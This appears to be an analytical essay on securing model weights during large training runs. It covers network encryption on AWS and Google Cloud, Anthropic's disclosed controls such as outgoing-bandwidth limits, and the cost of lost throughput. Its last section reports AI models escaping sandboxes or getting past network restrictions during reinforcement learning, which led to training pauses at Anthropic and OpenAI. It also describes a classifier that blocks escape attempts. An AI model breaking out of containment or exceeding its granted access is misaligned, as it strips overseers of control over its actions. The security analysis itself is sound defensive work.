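AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* lists the servers with this feature, including models with NVIDIA GPUs up to the B300 and GB200 and models with two generations of Amazon's own Trainium chips. The machines must also be in the same region and on the same private network, or on directly connected ones, and their traffic must not pass through a service such as a load balancer. An ordinary training job should meet these conditions. Customers who want to be certain that traffic is encrypted can set the network to an "enforce" mode, in which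 AWS drops unencrypted traffic.

AWS gives no measurements for its claim about performance. The claim is plausible for bandwidth, since Google's 1RMA card encrypted at its full line rate years ago, but a small delay per packet could still matter in tensor parallelism. Customers would find the claim hard to check because the encryption is automatic, so they can't run the same servers without it for comparison. The encryption presumably doesn't cover NVLink traffic, because that traffic doesn't pass through Nitro.

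This seems to contradict AWS's warning that SageMaker's optional encryption can lengthen training. Any slowdown probably occurs because the option adds a second layer of encryption, in software, to traffic that Nitro may already encrypt. AWS suggests the option can help customers comply with regulations, which may be the main reason to use it on newer servers.

The two forms of encryption also differ in who pays for them. Amazon pays for the Nitro circuits and presumably recovers the expense through its hourly prices, which customers pay whether or not they want encryption. A customer who turns on SageMaker's encryption option pays for any training time it adds.

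Google Cloud also encrypts and authenticates traffic between customers' virtual machines by default, according to its April 2025 description. Each pair of host machines agrees on a key and replaces it periodically, and network cards that support PSP do the encryption. The description excludes accelerator links (NVLink for GPUs and a similar connection for Google's TPUs) and does not mention RDMA between GPU servers.

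Google Cloud's default encryption may not cover RDMA. In its newer GPU servers, a Google-designed network card handles storage, management and other general traffic, while RDMA goes through a different card and network. However, Google promises to encrypt customer data within its networks unless it states otherwise, and its stated exceptions do not include RDMA. A customer with valuable weights should ask Google whether the default encryption covers RDMA before relying on it.

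Google is much clearer about isolation. Google Cloud's *RDMA network profiles* describes networks that have no internet access and no connection to a customer's other networks. Machines inside such a network can all contact each other by default. Customers can add a limited set of firewall rules on virtual machines, but not on A4X Max servers, which they rent as whole machines without Google's virtualization layer. StorageReview reports that Thinking Machines Lab uses these servers to expand training for one of its products.

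The RDMA networks also don't support packet mirroring, the Google feature that copies traffic to a monitoring system. Customers therefore get a strong job boundary but few ways to check or watch the traffic inside it. This arrangement is close to what supporters of the boundary-only approach recommend, although Google doesn't present it as taking a side.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter security for its new model, Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) mentions more than 100 new controls. One of them, described as "a more unique, experimental control", was a preliminary limit on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold model weights.

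The limit on outgoing traffic slows a theft and makes it easier to notice, because an unusual rise in traffic can alert the security systems, which then block it. Anthropic gave no figure for the limit but expected to lower it over time until even an attacker with deep access would find it very hard to remove the weights before being detected. Anthropic said that introducing the limit also helped by forcing its staff to find out how data was leaving its systems.

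Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that the limit would help it prepare. It listed segmentation and encryption among its measures for traffic inside its clusters but gave no details, so its statement leaves unclear whether accelerators encrypt the data they send one another.

The attackers Anthropic had in mind help to explain this emphasis. It aimed to stop criminals, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that process weights, but not states that specifically target the company or insiders who have such access. The attackers it aimed to stop are more likely to use a stolen account than to tap a cable in a data centre. The physical attacks Anthropic described were break-ins at offices and pressure on employees.

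In 2026, Anthropic tightened the boundary further by blocking all outgoing traffic from its clusters unless explicitly permitted, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also retired some shared internal services, each of which could have been an opening in a job's boundary.

Anthropic now also requires its internal services to verify one another's identity before they communicate, but it does not say that this check applies to exchanges between accelerators. If services verify identity only when they open a connection, the check would add little time even to a busy system.

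Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. At an assumed $500,000 per engineer per year, three months of their work would cost about $19 million. Protecting the boundary may therefore be expensive even if it never delays an accelerator, although much of this work also benefits later training runs.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 lists ten controls that protect model weights, as summarized in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). They include limits on outgoing bandwidth, network segmentation and two-person approval for access to weights. Encryption between accelerators is not among the ten, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic doesn't use it, because the company withheld its caveats on six of the controls and explains in its safety roadmap that it removes some details to avoid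 helping attackers.

The risk report again excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic believes that no leading developer can currently stop them, but it has begun to prepare for stricter isolation. In an update of 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had prototyped its main workflows under "extreme security practices" and examined which systems would take longest to change if it disconnected its operations from outside networks.

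### The price of lost throughput

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 accelerators for 90 days at $2.50 per accelerator hour. The run uses 216 million accelerator hours and costs $540 million, so each 1% of throughput is worth $5.4 million, and 20% is worth $108 million.

Finishing the same run costs more than this. With 20% less throughput, training takes 112.5 days instead of 90, and the extra 22.5 days cost $135 million. The developer could instead rent 125,000 accelerators and finish on time for the same cost, if that many were available and the larger group were just as efficient.

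The next table applies some of the earlier measurements and estimates to this run:

| Protection | Increase in step time | Extra time | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting network cards, favourable estimate | 0.4% | 9 hours | $2 million |
| VXLAN, if Alibaba's figure refers to training speed | 1% | 22 hours | $5 million |
| Encrypting network cards that lose 13% of their all-to-all bandwidth | 5% | 4.5 days | $27 million |
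| Confidential computing, as in Asad and Grunseid's mixture-of-experts test | 11% | 9.9 days | $59 million |
| Confidential computing, as in Verma and Drean's full fine-tuning on B300 | 27% | 24 days | $146 million |

The last two rows are the least certain because those tests used a single server with eight GPUs, and losses in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs could be higher or lower. Even so, the largest loss in the table is almost 70 times the smallest, so a single general figure for encryption would not be useful.

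A delay can also cost revenue. If the new model would earn $10 million a day, releasing it 22.5 days late would postpone $225 million of income, which is more than the additional computing costs. Some of that income might be lost for good if a competitor released a similar model first. A developer can avoid the delay by using spare accelerators. If it has none and can't get more, it has to accept the delay or train a smaller model.

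### How much theft a measure would have to prevent

Theft does not take the model away from its developer, so the loss is not simply the $540 million spent on training. The developer may lose customers and its lead over competitors, and the thief may use the model to harm others. Nobody can put a reliable figure on these losses, or on the probability of a theft. But a developer can work out how much a measure would have to reduce that probability to pay for itself:

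required reduction = cost of the measure / loss from a theft

The results, in percentage points per training run, are as follows:

| Assumed loss from a theft | Measure costing $2 million | Measure costing $27 million | Measure costing $135 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.2 | 2.7 | 13.5 |
| $10 billion | 0.02 | 0.27 | 1.35 |
| $100 billion | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.135 |

If a theft would cost $10 billion, the $2 million measure has to prevent one theft in every 5,000 training runs to pay for itself, and the $135 million measure has to prevent one in every 74. A developer could easily find the first worthwhile and the second not, without a precise estimate of either the loss or the risk.

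When estimating how much a measure reduces the risk of theft, a developer should count only the thefts it would stop. Encryption does little against stolen passwords, so a developer who expects nearly all thieves to use them should spend the money on the network boundary instead, however likely it thinks a theft is. A thief who cannot tap the training traffic might wait for the finished model, which crosses the network whenever a server loads it. Encrypting that transfer adds little cost because it doesn't happen in every training step.

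Sabotage changes the calculation, because a damaged model may be worthless to its owner. If tampering ruined a run, the developer would lose the $540 million it spent on computing. A measure costing $5.4 million per run would then pay for itself if it saved one run in 100, even if theft were not a concern. This favours encryption that detects changes over encryption that only hides the data.

The theft of model weights may harm people other than the developer. In 2025, Anthropic said it protected weights because a thief could run the model without its safeguards, for example to get help with biological or chemical weapons. A developer that counted only its own losses would spend too little on preventing theft. This is a reason for outside requirements such as the SL5 standard, though it doesn't show which measures they should include.

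### Own building or rented cloud

A developer with its own building can rely largely on guards, inspections and a few narrow exits, none of which slow the accelerators. The decision to encrypt the server network then depends mainly on whether its network cards can encrypt at full speed. If they can, the calculation above suggests that even a small risk of a tapped cable justifies spending the $2 million.

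A cloud provider's default encryption protects a customer's traffic from other customers and from eavesdroppers on the cables. It protects the traffic much less from the provider, whose own hardware encrypts and decrypts it. This limitation came up in a dispute on the forum LessWrong, which began when Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably not meeting its own security commitments. One question was whether Google, Microsoft or Amazon could extract Claude's weights if senior executives supported the attempt. Someone replying on Anthropic's behalf said that the company applied the same protections in every cloud, but declined to discuss particular partners.

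Developers who do not trust the provider can use confidential computing, whose overhead is listed in the last two rows of the cost table, or rely on contracts and audits. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, partners that run its models must keep them logically separate from other systems, log access and guard against their own insiders. These duties take no accelerator time, but the developer depends on the provider to fulfil them, and they may be hard to enforce evenly. In its latest risk report, Anthropic warns that its exposure grows as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in quality, according to ai.rud.is.

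Confidential computing is already spreading in smaller jobs. StorageReview describes a preview in which Google's Gemini models run on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs at customers' own sites, and confidential computing keeps customers' prompts and fine-tuning data secret even from cloud operators. A 20% slowdown adds little to the cost of a job that uses a few servers for a few days. Eight GPUs at $2.50 an hour each cost $480 a day, so even a full extra day is a minor expense. The same slowdown is much harder to accept for someone training on 100,000 accelerators.

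### One tenant or many, one site or several

Customers who share a cluster need segmentation, which slows training very little. A developer that has a cluster to itself may still want to separate its own jobs. On Google's A4X Max servers, where customers cannot set firewall rules for the RDMA network, this would mean giving each job a separate network. That is practical for a few large jobs but could be tedious for hundreds of small ones.

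Connections between sites need encryption in any case, and it adds very little to the delay that distance causes. An extra 10 µs would lengthen the 22 ms round trip in the ScaleAcross experiment by about 0.05%.

Cloud providers already encrypt many of these connections. Amazon encrypts all traffic between its availability zones (separate groups of data centres in one region) and all traffic between regions on its own network. Google confines each RDMA network to one zone, so a training job that spans zones has to connect them over Google's ordinary network. That network encrypts traffic between virtual machines by default when they use internal addresses.

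A developer who follows the SL5 draft could not rely on this encryption to protect weights and might be unable to train across sites.

### Pre-training or reinforcement learning with tools

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, needs few outside connections because the developer can load the text in advance. The training program also never runs anything the model writes. In reinforcement learning with tools, the model attempts tasks by running code or using other software, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. A model may then find a way around a network restriction because doing so helps it complete a task. Anthropic now treats its own models breaking out of its systems as a security risk, alongside theft of weights.

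Encryption inside the job doesn't prevent this, because the model's requests reach the network as legitimate traffic. The developer needs a closed environment, or sandbox, for the model's tools, and must decide whether to put it inside or outside the boundary around the weights. A sandbox outside the boundary keeps code written by the model away from the weights, but all text the model sends to its tools then has to cross the boundary.

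This text can use up a tight limit on outgoing data. Suppose 10,000 copies of the model each send 50 tokens per second to their tools, at 4 bytes per token. Together they send 2 MB per second, twice the limit of 1 MB per second assumed in an earlier example. If the developer doubles the limit, an attacker who used all of it could steal 1 TB of weights in 5.8 days instead of 11.6. Pre-training would not need the higher limit.

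Checks on a model's actions fit into the training schedule much more easily than checks on packets. Anthropic built a classifier for its evaluations to detect attempts to escape the sandbox and block them before the tool runs, and it now uses a modified version in its riskier training environments. If a copy of the model calls a tool every 20 seconds and each check takes half a second, the checks slow that copy by about 2.5%, and the accelerators can serve other copies in the meantime. Accelerators exchange data with each other far too often for a half-second check on each exchange.

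When these defences fail, the developer may have to stop training. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during evaluations. Most of this training has resumed, but some environments stayed closed until people could review them. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent in a training run got past network restrictions. Such pauses can reduce throughput more than routine protection does. If the 100,000 accelerators in the example stood idle, each day would cost $6 million, slightly more than a 1% loss of throughput over the whole 90 days. The developer could reduce that loss by giving the accelerators work that the pause did not cover.
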